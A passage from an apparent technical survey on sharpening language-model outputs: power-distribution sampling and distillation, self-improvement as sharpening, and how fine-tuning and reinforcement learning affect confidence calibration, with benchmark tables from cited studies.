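Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, write the factor as exp(−(s − 1)H). Here H is the Rényi entropy of the continuations, log(Σ p(c | v)^s)/(1 − s), which, like ordinary entropy, measures how spread out they are. For s = 2, exp(H) is the effective number of continuations, which is 4 for A and 1.2 for B. If two tokens have continuations with the same Rényi entropy, their factors are equal, and temperature gives the same odds between them as the power distribution. Otherwise, the power distribution gives more weight than temperature does to the token with the more predictable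 continuation.

The look-ahead factor can become extreme in long outputs. Suppose the tokens after a choice are independent, and one option leads to 0.05 nats more Rényi entropy per token than another. Over 100 tokens with s = 4, the factor divides the odds of the higher-entropy option by e¹⁵, or about three million. Each additional uncertain token also multiplies the factor by a number below 1, so the power distribution tends to favour short outputs.

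Ji and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that has to add 2 and 2. The model guesses with probability 0.6, which gives the right answer 55% of the time, and plans with probability 0.4, which gives the right answer 95% of the time. With s = 4, token-level sharpening makes it plan only 16% of the time and answer correctly 74% of the time. Under the power distribution, it plans 55% of the time and answers correctly 86% of the time. But this gain depends on the model being right when it is confident. If planning led to the wrong answer 95% of the time, the model would be right 31% of the time under the power distribution and 58% of the time under token-level sharpening.

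### When likelier answers are better answers

Tomihari and Sato give an exact condition for whether sharpening helps. As s increases, the average reward under the power distribution changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the reward and the log-probability of the answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this rate is

P(1 − P) × (average log-probability of correct answers − average log-probability of wrong answers)

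where the power distribution at the current s determines P and both averages. A little more sharpening raises accuracy on a question if its correct answers are likelier, on average, than its wrong ones, and lowers accuracy if they are less likely. As a control, Tomihari and Sato sharpened a model with random weights. The log-probability of its answers rose, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

This suggests using log-probability itself as a reward. With the reward log p₀(y), the solution of KL-regularised training becomes

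p(y) = p₀(y) exp(log p₀(y)/β) / Z = p₀(y)^(1 + 1/β) / Z

which is a power distribution with s = 1 + 1/β, so a penalty of β = 1/3 gives s = 4. Unlike a checker's reward, this one increases the odds of whichever answer was already likelier, correct or not.

The formula holds only if the reward comes from a frozen copy of the base model. If the reward were instead the log-probability under the model being trained, it would grow as the model sharpened, and the objective would be (1 − β) Σ p log p + β Σ p log p₀. The solution is then a power distribution with s = β/(β − 1) if β is above 1. If β is 1 or less, the solution puts all the probability on the base model's most likely answer.

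### Self-improvement as sharpening

Several research groups have found that language models can improve by training on their own outputs without outside feedback, even though such training adds no information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the improvement as sharpening. A model can easily compute the probability of a given output, but finding its most likely output is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known method is fast on every model. The most likely output may therefore be a good answer that ordinary sampling rarely finds, and training can make it easy to find.

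By one definition, a model is sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the base model's most likely output a probability of at least 1 − δ. If δ is below one half, greedy search finds that output on those prompts.

How hard this is depends on the coverage coefficient, the average of 1/p₀(y*) over prompts, where y* is the most likely output for each prompt. For one prompt, 1/p₀(y*) is the expected number of draws needed to get y*, about 2.8 in the two-token example. One difficult prompt can dominate the average. If y* has a probability of 0.5 on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, the coefficient is about 10,000.

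Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the coverage coefficient divided by ε². Drawing many outputs for each prompt and fine-tuning on the likeliest one comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning with log-probability as the reward can do better by deliberately exploring outputs that the base model would rarely produce. This result requires y* to be likelier than every other output by a clear margin, and the method helps only if the class of models has a suitable structure.

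Good coverage of the single most likely output is doubtful for long answers. Tomihari and Sato measured an average log-probability of −0.061 nats per token for low-temperature solutions to mathematics problems. At that rate, a 600-token solution has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. Huang and colleagues also prove results for a looser goal that accepts outputs with nearly the highest log-probability, which requires much less coverage. Their evidence that coverage is good in practice is that 50 samples almost always included a correct answer, but a question can have a huge number of correct answers, so finding one is much easier than finding the most likely output.

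They tested the idea by drawing 50 outputs per question and choosing the one with the highest total log-probability. This beat plain sampling for every combination of model and task, and greedy search for some. Correct outputs also tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones. But that comparison pools different questions, so part of the pattern may come from easy questions, where answers have higher probabilities and are more often correct. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, because short answers that skipped the reasoning had the highest total log-probability.

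Fine-tuning on the chosen outputs also helped somewhat. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small instruction-tuned model, accuracy was 19% higher in relative terms than with greedy search on competition mathematics, but only 2% higher on school mathematics. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run.

### Sampling from the power distribution

We cannot sample directly from the power distribution, because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible output. Karan and Du avoid computing the constant by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The sampler starts with some text, picks a position at random, and rewrites everything from there on. It then accepts the new version y′ in place of the old version y with probability

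min{1, [p(y′)^s × q(y | y′)] / [p(y)^s × q(y′ | y)]}

where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. The normalising constant cancels from the ratio. In the two-token example with s = 2, suppose that each proposal is a complete rewrite by plain sampling. The ratio is then p(y′)/p(y). A move from an output with probability 0.15 to the one with probability 0.36 always succeeds, and the reverse move succeeds 42% of the time. After enough steps, the sampler visits each output as often as the power distribution requires.

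For real models, Karan and Du extend the text in blocks of 192 tokens and make ten rewriting attempts after each block. They use s = 4 and generate the rewrites at temperature 0.25. They test the method on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The GRPO model in the table is the same base model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

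| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy (%) | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the GRPO model had not been trained on. But lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. Power sampling also generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This ratio grows in proportion to the length of the output, so with the same settings, an answer ten times as long would need 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling would use for it.

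Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor directly. Σ p(c | v)^s is the average of p(c | v)^(s−1) over continuations sampled from the model, so they draw eight short continuations for each of eight candidates and average this quantity over them. They then correct most of the bias that comes from dividing one estimate by another. On MATH500, the same model scored 75.8% and took 0.22 minutes per question instead of 2.5. However, a majority vote over 16 ordinary answers scored 78.9%, higher than either kind of power sampling and slightly higher than GRPO. Voting requires short final answers that a program can compare. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 67.0%, compared with 70.8% for power sampling.

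A third method, Power-SMC, samples many candidate answers in parallel at temperature 1/s. At each step, it raises every possible next token's probability to the power s and multiplies the candidate's weight by the sum of the results, which is close to 1 when the model is confident. When the weights become too uneven, it drops candidates with low weights and copies those with high ones. In the two-token example with s = 2, the second token multiplies the weight by 0.25 after A and by 0.82 after B. These are the look-ahead factors, so with enough candidates the reweighting lowers A's probability from the token-level 0.69 to the sequence-level 0.41.

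### Do the samplers reach their target?

With unlimited computation, all three methods sample exactly from the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues argue that with realistic amounts, they search for likely text instead. In Metropolis–Hastings sampling, the log-probabilities of two versions often differ by tens of nats, so the sampler accepts almost any likelier rewrite and then gets stuck on it. The method of Ji and colleagues has a similar problem. If one sampled continuation is 10 nats likelier than the others, then at s = 4 it counts e³⁰ times as much in the average, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that continuation.

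Talwar and colleagues ran Power-SMC with 64 candidates and tracked the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted candidates that would give equally precise estimates. It fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the candidates that survived to the end had only six distinct openings among them. Raising s from 1.5 to 4 should have considerably changed how likely the final answers were, but it had little effect.

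They then built a cruder search that runs 16 candidates at temperature 0.25 and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. They also tried choosing among finished answers by either total log-probability or average log-probability per token.

| MATH500 accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
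| Likeliest finished answer, total | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Likeliest finished answer, average | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Keeping the likeliest every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |

In mathematics, the crude search recovered most or all of Power-SMC's advantage over a low temperature. On GPQA Diamond, it did worse than a low temperature on all three models and scored 1.5 to 3 points below Power-SMC. The gap with Power-SMC is only three to six questions, so it is weak evidence for either side. The crude search also compares the probabilities of partial outputs, much as Power-SMC does. Its success shows that the exact weights matter little, but not that information from beyond the next token is useless.

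Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, agree that Metropolis–Hastings sampling can get stuck. When the sampler cuts an answer at a random point and rewrites the rest, the cut usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so the rewrite changes only details. They instead cut where the entropy of the next token has just jumped, which is often where the model chooses a method. In most of their tests, this beat choosing the best of several finished answers when both methods generated the same number of tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, it also beat a sequential Monte Carlo sampler, the kind of method that Power-SMC uses, in mathematics, programming and science.

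In *Sharpen Without Search*, Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) explain why dropping unfinished answers might matter so much. They graded every candidate that Power-SMC produced and found that correct finished answers together had no more weight than their share of the candidates. All of the improvement came from dropping unfinished answers. Their conclusion that reranking finished answers by model probability should not be expected to help is too broad. Tomihari and Sato took four low-temperature answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 68.3% to 75.6%, compared with 71.4% for power sampling. Averaging per token removes the preference for short answers, which may be why it works better than total log-probability.

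### Training a model to absorb the sharpening

Sampling methods have to repeat their search for every question. Tomihari and Sato instead ran power sampling on 500 training problems and fine-tuned the model on the results with the ordinary log-likelihood loss. If the samples follow a power distribution, a model that minimizes this loss perfectly will follow the same distribution. The trained model scored 64.3% on MATH500 with plain sampling. At temperature 0.25 it scored 72.2%, slightly more than the original model with power sampling.

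Potraghloo and colleagues call their method On-Policy Power Distillation. "On-policy" means that the model in training, the student, writes the answers it learns from. For each question, it writes 16 candidates at temperature 1/s in blocks of 64 tokens, with s = 4 for most of the training. A frozen copy of the original model scores each block, and Power-SMC drops and copies candidates as usual. The student then trains on the loss

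−Σ wᵢ log p(yᵢ) + λ × KL

In the simplest version, the weight wᵢ is proportional to p₀(yᵢ)^s/q(yᵢ), where q is the probability with which the student generated the answer. At the start of training, this favours answers in which the model was confident throughout. The KL term keeps each of the student's next-token distributions close to that of the frozen copy at temperature 1/s. This guards against collapse but pulls the student towards token-level sharpening. The method uses no reference answers.

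On 250 of the MATH500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one sample and 79.2% when Power-SMC used 16 candidates. Training without the anchor raised the one-sample score to 78.4%, an improvement 94% as large as the one from the search. Running the search on the trained model added only 1.6 points. Two more training runs gave similar or slightly better results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many kinds of training, even with random rewards, so results on other models matter more. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 3.3 points with the anchor and lost 1.5 without it, but neither change is much larger than the standard error of 2.9 points.

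Potraghloo and colleagues measured how much sharpening the student had learned by plotting its log-probabilities for the 200 most likely next tokens against those of the original model. If training had raised every token probability to the same power, the points would lie on a line whose slope is the exponent. The researchers varied the anchor strength λ, using a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a frozen 7-billion-parameter scorer.

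| Training | Absorbed exponent |
|---|---|
| No anchor (λ = 0) | 2.02 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.28 |
| λ = 1 | 1.24 |
| λ = 2 | 1.19 |
| Anchor only, without weights or dropped candidates | 1.14 |

Even without the anchor, the exponent reached only about half its target of 4. It was 1.21 on text the original model wrote, so the sharpening applies mainly to the kind of answers the student writes.

The slope measures token-level sharpening, so it is a poor test of whether the student has reached the power distribution. In the two-token example, a model that had learned the squared output probabilities perfectly would have a slope of −0.93 at the first token, because the odds between A and B reverse, and a slope of 2 after B. The measured exponents show that the student became sharper, but not how much look-ahead it learned.

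### What depends on the exact target

Two comparisons suggest that information about whole outputs contributes something that a lower temperature cannot. Potraghloo and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with only the anchor, which trains the model to imitate the frozen copy at temperature 0.25. Sampled at that temperature, it scored 68.3% on MATH500, slightly below the untrained model's 70.1%, while the version trained with output weights and no anchor scored 78.5%. They also trained a DeepSeek model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Lowering that model's temperature left its MATH500 score at 47.1%, but On-Policy Power Distillation raised it to 51.5%, a gain of 4.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.9).

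It is less clear that getting closer to the power distribution makes a model better. Talwar and colleagues tested this by training models with the log-probability reward and a KL penalty, a method they call Power-RLOO. They start from the model at temperature 1/s, so training only has to add the look-ahead factor. Their loss equals the divergence from the power distribution minus the logarithm of the normalising constant. Because that constant is unknown, the loss shows whether a model is getting closer to the power distribution but not how far away it still is.

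The results varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, the best of any method tested. A milder exponent of 1.5 raised its pass@k at large k. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500, three points below Power-SMC. The base model Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers and had no usable score.

That collapse is expected from the look-ahead factor, since every uncertain token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning protects a model by teaching it how long an answer should be, and that the samplers avoid the collapse only because they never reach their target. On-Policy Power Distillation explicitly removes the advantage of stopping early. When a candidate finishes early, its weight keeps falling at the average rate of the unfinished ones. The power distribution has no such correction, so the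 method's success is evidence for sharpening whole outputs, but not for the power distribution as the exact target.

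## Confidence and calibration

In the running example, a sharpening exponent of s = 2 makes the model overconfident about translation A by 0.16. The error depends on the data as well as on s. With two possible answers, an exponent of 2 turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.69, 0.75 into 0.90 and 0.95 into 0.997. The error is zero when the two answers are equally likely or one is certain, and it peaks at 0.15 when the likelier answer has a probability of about 0.75.

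### Repair with a temperature

If the exponent s is the same everywhere, one temperature removes the error completely. Raising d^s to the power 1/s gives d again, so the right temperature is τ = s = 1/(1 − a), where a is the loss exponent. For a = 0.5, this is 2. No temperature can correct the linear loss, because its ideal solution gives both B and C a probability of zero and the difference between them can't be recovered.

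A trained model rarely reaches the ideal solution, so developers cannot calculate the temperature from the formula. Instead, they choose the value that works best on held-out examples, a method that Guo and colleagues called temperature scaling.

A single temperature can't fully correct sharpening that varies between inputs. Suppose a model answers two kinds of question, each with two possible answers, and the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. Training has not changed the model's confidence on the first kind, which is 0.70, but has sharpened the second with s = 3, raising confidence to 0.93. A temperature of 1.91 brings the average confidence back to 0.70, but confidence is now 0.61 on the first kind and 0.79 on the second. The calibration error falls only from 0.11 to 0.09. The length-adjusted score of Shao and colleagues would cause this problem because it sharpens short outputs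 more than long ones. DEFT would also cause it because it uses a different exponent for each token.

Temperature also does not undo sharpening of whole outputs. In the two-token example, squaring the output probabilities lowered the probability of starting with A from 0.60 to 0.41. A temperature of 2 on each token restores the second token's probabilities exactly, but it raises A only to 0.45. No temperature can raise A above 0.5, because the sharpened model gives B a higher probability than A and temperature never changes that order.

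### Three measures of confidence

When a model picks one label, its confidence is the probability of that label. For generated text, researchers use several measures that can disagree.

One measure of confidence is the probability of the text, in total or averaged per token. The total is nearly useless for long answers, because a model can word the same solution in many ways and each wording has a tiny probability. Averaging per token avoids the tiny numbers, but an average of 0.98 describes how predictable the wording is, not how often the answer is right. Perplexity, a common version, is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so low perplexity means high confidence.

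Agreement among sampled answers suits calibration better, because it estimates the model's total probability for an answer over all its wordings. If 14 of 20 samples end in the same final answer, the estimate is 0.7. However, generating the samples takes extra compute.

A model can also output its confidence as text, such as "90%". Sharpening changes this number too, because it is generated like any other text. If a model outputs "90%" with probability 0.6 and "60%" with probability 0.4, its average stated confidence is 78%. Squaring and renormalizing those probabilities raises the average to about 81%, whether or not the answers have improved.

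Studies also evaluate confidence measures in different ways. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

### Losses that flatten the distribution

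Some losses push in the opposite direction from the sharpening family. The focal loss, which researchers developed for image recognition, multiplies the log-likelihood loss by a factor that shrinks as the model gets better at an example:

−(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 0 this is the log-likelihood loss. For any score function f, the ideal solution is flatter than the data where p × f′(p) falls as p rises. Here that product is

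w(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, base their analysis on this function. As p goes from 0 to 1, the function starts at 1, rises to a peak, falls back through 1 before p reaches 0.5, and ends at 0. They prove that the focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero, although its ideal solution still ranks the options correctly. The solution is always underconfident when its top probability is above 0.5, and it can be overconfident when there are many options and none stands out. For γ = 2, it is overconfident if its top probability is below about 0.10 and underconfident if it is above about 0.30. The solution matches the true probabilities exactly when they are one-hot or split evenly between some of the options.

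Because d(x) is proportional to p(x)/w(p(x)) at the minimum, a fixed formula recovers the true probabilities from the model's. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) uses this to split the focal loss into a map that applies the formula and a proper loss that scores the result. With two options, the map is almost identical to temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. For γ = 2, it roughly raises the probabilities to the power 2.7 and renormalises. An event with a true probability of 0.8 gets a prediction of about 0.63, which the map turns back into 0.8. Komisarenko and Kull describe the map as raising confidence for every γ, but this cannot hold in the overconfident region that Charoenphakdee and colleagues found. A language model's vocabulary is easily large enough for that region to matter.

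Label smoothing changes the target instead. It takes a share ε of the probability away from the training output and spreads it evenly over all V options, which gives the loss

−(1 − ε) log p(x) − (ε/V) Σ log p(y)

Label smoothing is a log-likelihood loss on altered data, so the ideal model matches the altered distribution, (1 − ε) d(x) + ε/V, where d(x) is the probability of token x in the original data and V is the vocabulary size. Unlike a temperature, it gives some probability even to tokens that are impossible in the data. With ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000, a token that is certain in the data gets a probability of 0.900003, and all the others share the rest.

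The confidence penalty subtracts β times the entropy H of the prediction from the loss:

−log p(x) + β Σ p(y) log p(y)

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier for the total as before, gives

d(x) = p(x) × [1 + β (log p(x) + H)]

The bracketed term is above 1 for options whose log-probability is higher than the model's average, so the model gives those options less probability than they have in the data.

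| Loss | A | B | C | Error in confidence for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Sharpening, a = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | +0.16 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

### Why a flatter target can help

Training a model to be underconfident makes sense only if something else makes it overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that classifiers become overconfident by overfitting to the training examples. Komisarenko and Kull report that classifiers trained with the log-likelihood loss often need temperatures between 1.5 and 3. The same temperatures would correct the overconfidence of an ideal solution with a loss exponent between 0.33 and 0.67, so overfitting can sharpen a classifier as much as a loss designed to do so.

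Classifiers trained with the focal loss often need a temperature close to 1. Komisarenko and Kull attribute this to two errors that cancel, underconfidence on the training data caused by the loss and overconfidence on new data caused by overfitting. For the errors to cancel, γ must suit the dataset. In one earlier comparison they cite, the recommended value was 3, while in another the best value was 10.

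Proper losses do not protect against overfitting, even when two are combined. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, used the sum of the log-likelihood loss and the Brier score to train models to choose among listed options. On a test set drawn largely from unfamiliar sources, the models' ECE ranged from about 0.07 to 0.14. The main model applies the same layers several times before it answers. Between the third and eighth passes, its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.0%, but its ECE also rose from 0.082 to 0.093 because its confidence kept growing after most answers had stopped changing.

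### Calibration after supervised fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines how ordinary log-likelihood fine-tuning affects confidence in generated text. It covers six models, three tasks (translation, question answering and school mathematics) and twelve scores, based on token probabilities, agreement between repeated outputs, or both. It measures how well each score ranks outputs by quality using the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if discarding the least confident outputs first also discards the worst ones first, and 0 if the ranking is no better than random. After fine-tuning, the ratio was lower in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and higher in 104.

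The even split is probably misleading. Some of the scores, such as token entropy, go up when the model is less confident, and the results suggest that the researchers did not reverse their signs. For BART, a small older model, the ratio on question answering rose by 0.626 for average token probability and fell by 0.638 for average token entropy, but both figures describe the same improvement. Average token probability goes up with confidence, so it needs no sign reversal. Its ratio rose for all six models in question answering and for five in translation, but for only two in mathematics.

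Training tended to raise token probabilities whether or not the output improved. Between the first and last rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B became more confident in 51% of its question-answering outputs while their quality fell, and less confident in 12% while their quality rose. Flan-T5 was a clear exception in translation, where it lost confidence in 80% of its outputs while they got better.

These results concern the log-likelihood loss and the order of the scores, so they do not show how a sharpening loss affects calibration error. The theory predicts that a model trained with a = 0.5 will need about twice the temperature on held-out text as a log-likelihood model trained on the same data, and that one trained with the linear loss will need far more. The earlier results for Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the linear loss and DEFT are accuracies, so they cannot test this prediction. Fitting a temperature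 to the same trained models would test it with little compute.

### Calibration after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a reputation for making models overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, and its average confidence on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. Their formula defines confidence as the product of all the token probabilities. A product that high is implausible for a long solution, so the figure is probably an average per token.

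An optimal solution to the sharpening objective does not have to put all its probability on a single answer, because every distribution that gives the correct answers a total probability of 1 is optimal. A model with such a distribution would also always be right, which would justify full confidence. These points refute the argument that overconfidence is built into the objective. A more convincing argument for expecting overconfidence is that a network that becomes extremely confident on its training questions will also be confident on similar questions that it cannot solve.

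*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also measured stated confidence before and after reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness. The table gives the figures.

| Study and model | Test | Confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Token probability | 49.0 → 60.4 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
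| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Stated | 46.4 → 57.4 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Stated | 43.9 → 70.6 | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Programming | Stated | 45.5 → 58.1 | 0.42 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Stated | 55.6 → 66.6 | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Other tasks | Stated | 51.4 → 47.2 | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.65 → 0.55 |

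ECE fell wherever the test resembled the training data, mainly because accuracy rose while confidence was already near its limit. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, average confidence in Lee and Lee's mathematics tests was 0.98 before training and 0.99 after. On their other tasks, which include factual questions and science, confidence rose from about 0.85 to 0.95 while accuracy fell. The harm to calibration is therefore clearest on tasks the training did not cover.

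Ma and colleagues base their claim of worse calibration on a different measure, which adds up only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probabilities, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By definition, this sum cannot exceed ECE, but the ECE in the same comparison is 0.248, so the measure is weak evidence for their claim.

The ranking of answers to the same question may worsen more. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, use perplexity to measure confidence and compute how often a correct answer has lower perplexity than a wrong one. During GRPO training, accuracy rose but this rate fell. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, it ended at 0.54, barely better than chance.

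They trace the problem to how GRPO compares answers. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, its average update follows the gradient of

(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) × (R₁ − R₂)

averaged over pairs of answers, where ℓ is an answer's average log-probability per token and R its reward. This widens the gap between correct and wrong answers, but it gives as much credit for widening a gap that is already in the right direction as for reversing a wrong one. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 nats in one pair and by 0.5 in another. Changing the leads to 5 and −1 raises their sum, though the second pair is now in the wrong order. Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude that GRPO inevitably misaligns training with calibration. Their proof shows only that better ranking is not guaranteed, and AUROC rose in three of the five comparisons of stated confidence above.

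Their method, CAPO, replaces the product with the loss log(1 + exp(−gap/τ)), where the gap is the correct answer's lead and τ sets the scale. With τ = 0.5, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if the correct answer trails by 1 nat and 0.12 if it leads by 1 nat. CAPO also ignores correct answers with very high perplexity under the base model, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers with very low perplexity, which may contain only a small error. The 7-billion-parameter model's ranking score on AIME 2025 rose to 0.79, with accuracy similar to GRPO's or better. Wang, Lou and colleagues did not measure ECE, because perplexity is not a probability of being correct.

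### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues claim that when a model is overconfident, training it in the direction that improves accuracy makes calibration worse. In their proof, each possible answer has a fixed confidence, and correct answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Training moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, which raises an average confidence that was already too high.

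The proof treats accuracy as fixed when it computes the calibration gradient, but accuracy is rising at the same time. Calibration depends on the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If correct answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85, moving 10 percentage points of probability from wrong to correct answers raises accuracy by 10 points and average confidence by 1, so the gap shrinks by 9. In general, average confidence rises by the amount of probability moved times the difference between the two confidence averages. That difference cannot exceed 1, so under the proof's assumptions, better accuracy never widens the gap. A conflict between accuracy and calibration needs another cause, such as training that makes the model more confident in everything it writes.

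A trade-off can arise when one reward has to serve both purposes. A method called RLCR gives the reward

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the model solves a question with probability P and states c = P, its expected reward is P − P(1 − P) = P². Stating anything else lowers the reward and solving the question more often raises it, so the ideal solution is both accurate and calibrated.

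If a model's stated confidence equals its probability P of answering correctly, RLCR maximises P² instead of P. In training, a question that the model solves 10% of the time therefore gets a ninth of the weight of one that it solves 90% of the time. The log P objective does the reverse and gives hard questions more weight. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels RLCR's difference in weight only if every answer to a question states the same confidence.

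Results from Ma and colleagues fit this account. When the RLCR and GRPO models both had to state their confidence, RLCR scored higher on the three easier tests (for example, 90.2% against 88.0% on MATH500) but lower on the two hardest (32.8% against 40.0% on AIME 2024). Each AIME has only 30 questions, so this pattern is weak evidence at best.

### Methods that report improving both

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, separates the reward for the reasoning and answer, which depends on correctness, from the reward for the stated confidence, which depends on how close it is to a target. The target combines whether that answer was correct with the share of correct answers in its group. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy on five mathematics tests, about the same as GRPO, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128. When they removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

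DCPO's benefit was smaller when Fan and colleagues tested it in their own setup. It was slightly more accurate than GRPO in mathematics (72.2% against 70.6%), but its ECE was slightly higher (0.217 against 0.199). They attribute much of the difficulty to stating confidence as a sampled number. Models use only a few values and often give the same one to correct and wrong answers. Averaging the number over the model's own distribution, instead of sampling it, raised the GRPO model's AUROC in mathematics from 0.78 to 0.86 with no further training.

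CREDO reserves two tokens, H and L, and defines confidence as p(H)/(p(H) + p(L)) at a fixed place after the answer. This is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so training can reduce its squared error directly. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose result is far from the model's confidence, such as an unexpected success. In one training run, it reached 75.3% accuracy in mathematics with an ECE of 0.094, both better than GRPO's averages. Without the extra weighting, the figures were 72.1% and 0.122. Calibration training therefore did not reduce accuracy here, and much of the gain in accuracy came from the extra weighting.

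In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that, before reinforcement learning, three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of answers. This makes calibration harder to train, because reinforcement learning uses only the confidence values the model samples, and the gradient for each value is proportional to its probability. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5, and the model can state either 0.95 or 0.5. If it states 0.5 only 1% of the time, the push towards 0.5 is about 25 times weaker than if it stated each value half the time.

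When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, which uses a calibration reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. To address this, they add CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). They then train on equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns to state low confidence on wrong answers without learning to imitate their reasoning. CalibSFT improved both ECE and AUROC across five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy.

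Lee and Lee change the reward instead. Their method, RL-ARC, has the model state separate confidences in its reasoning and its answer. The reward penalises disagreement between the two when the answer is correct, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On Qwen3-8B in mathematics, accuracy was 66.1%, half a point below plain reinforcement learning, but ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.15. On the other tasks, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 51.6% and ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.17. A Llama model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 59.5% to 56.7%.

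Developers can also leave the trained model unchanged and train a separate estimator to predict whether its answers are right. This takes little compute and can work well on familiar questions. In Lee and Lee's mathematics tests, it gave the Qwen3-8B model an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.83, the same AUROC as RL-ARC, without lowering accuracy. But the estimator did not transfer to the other tasks, where reinforcement learning had done the most damage. Its AUROC there was 0.57, compared with 0.69 for RL-ARC.

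## Diversity and mode collapse

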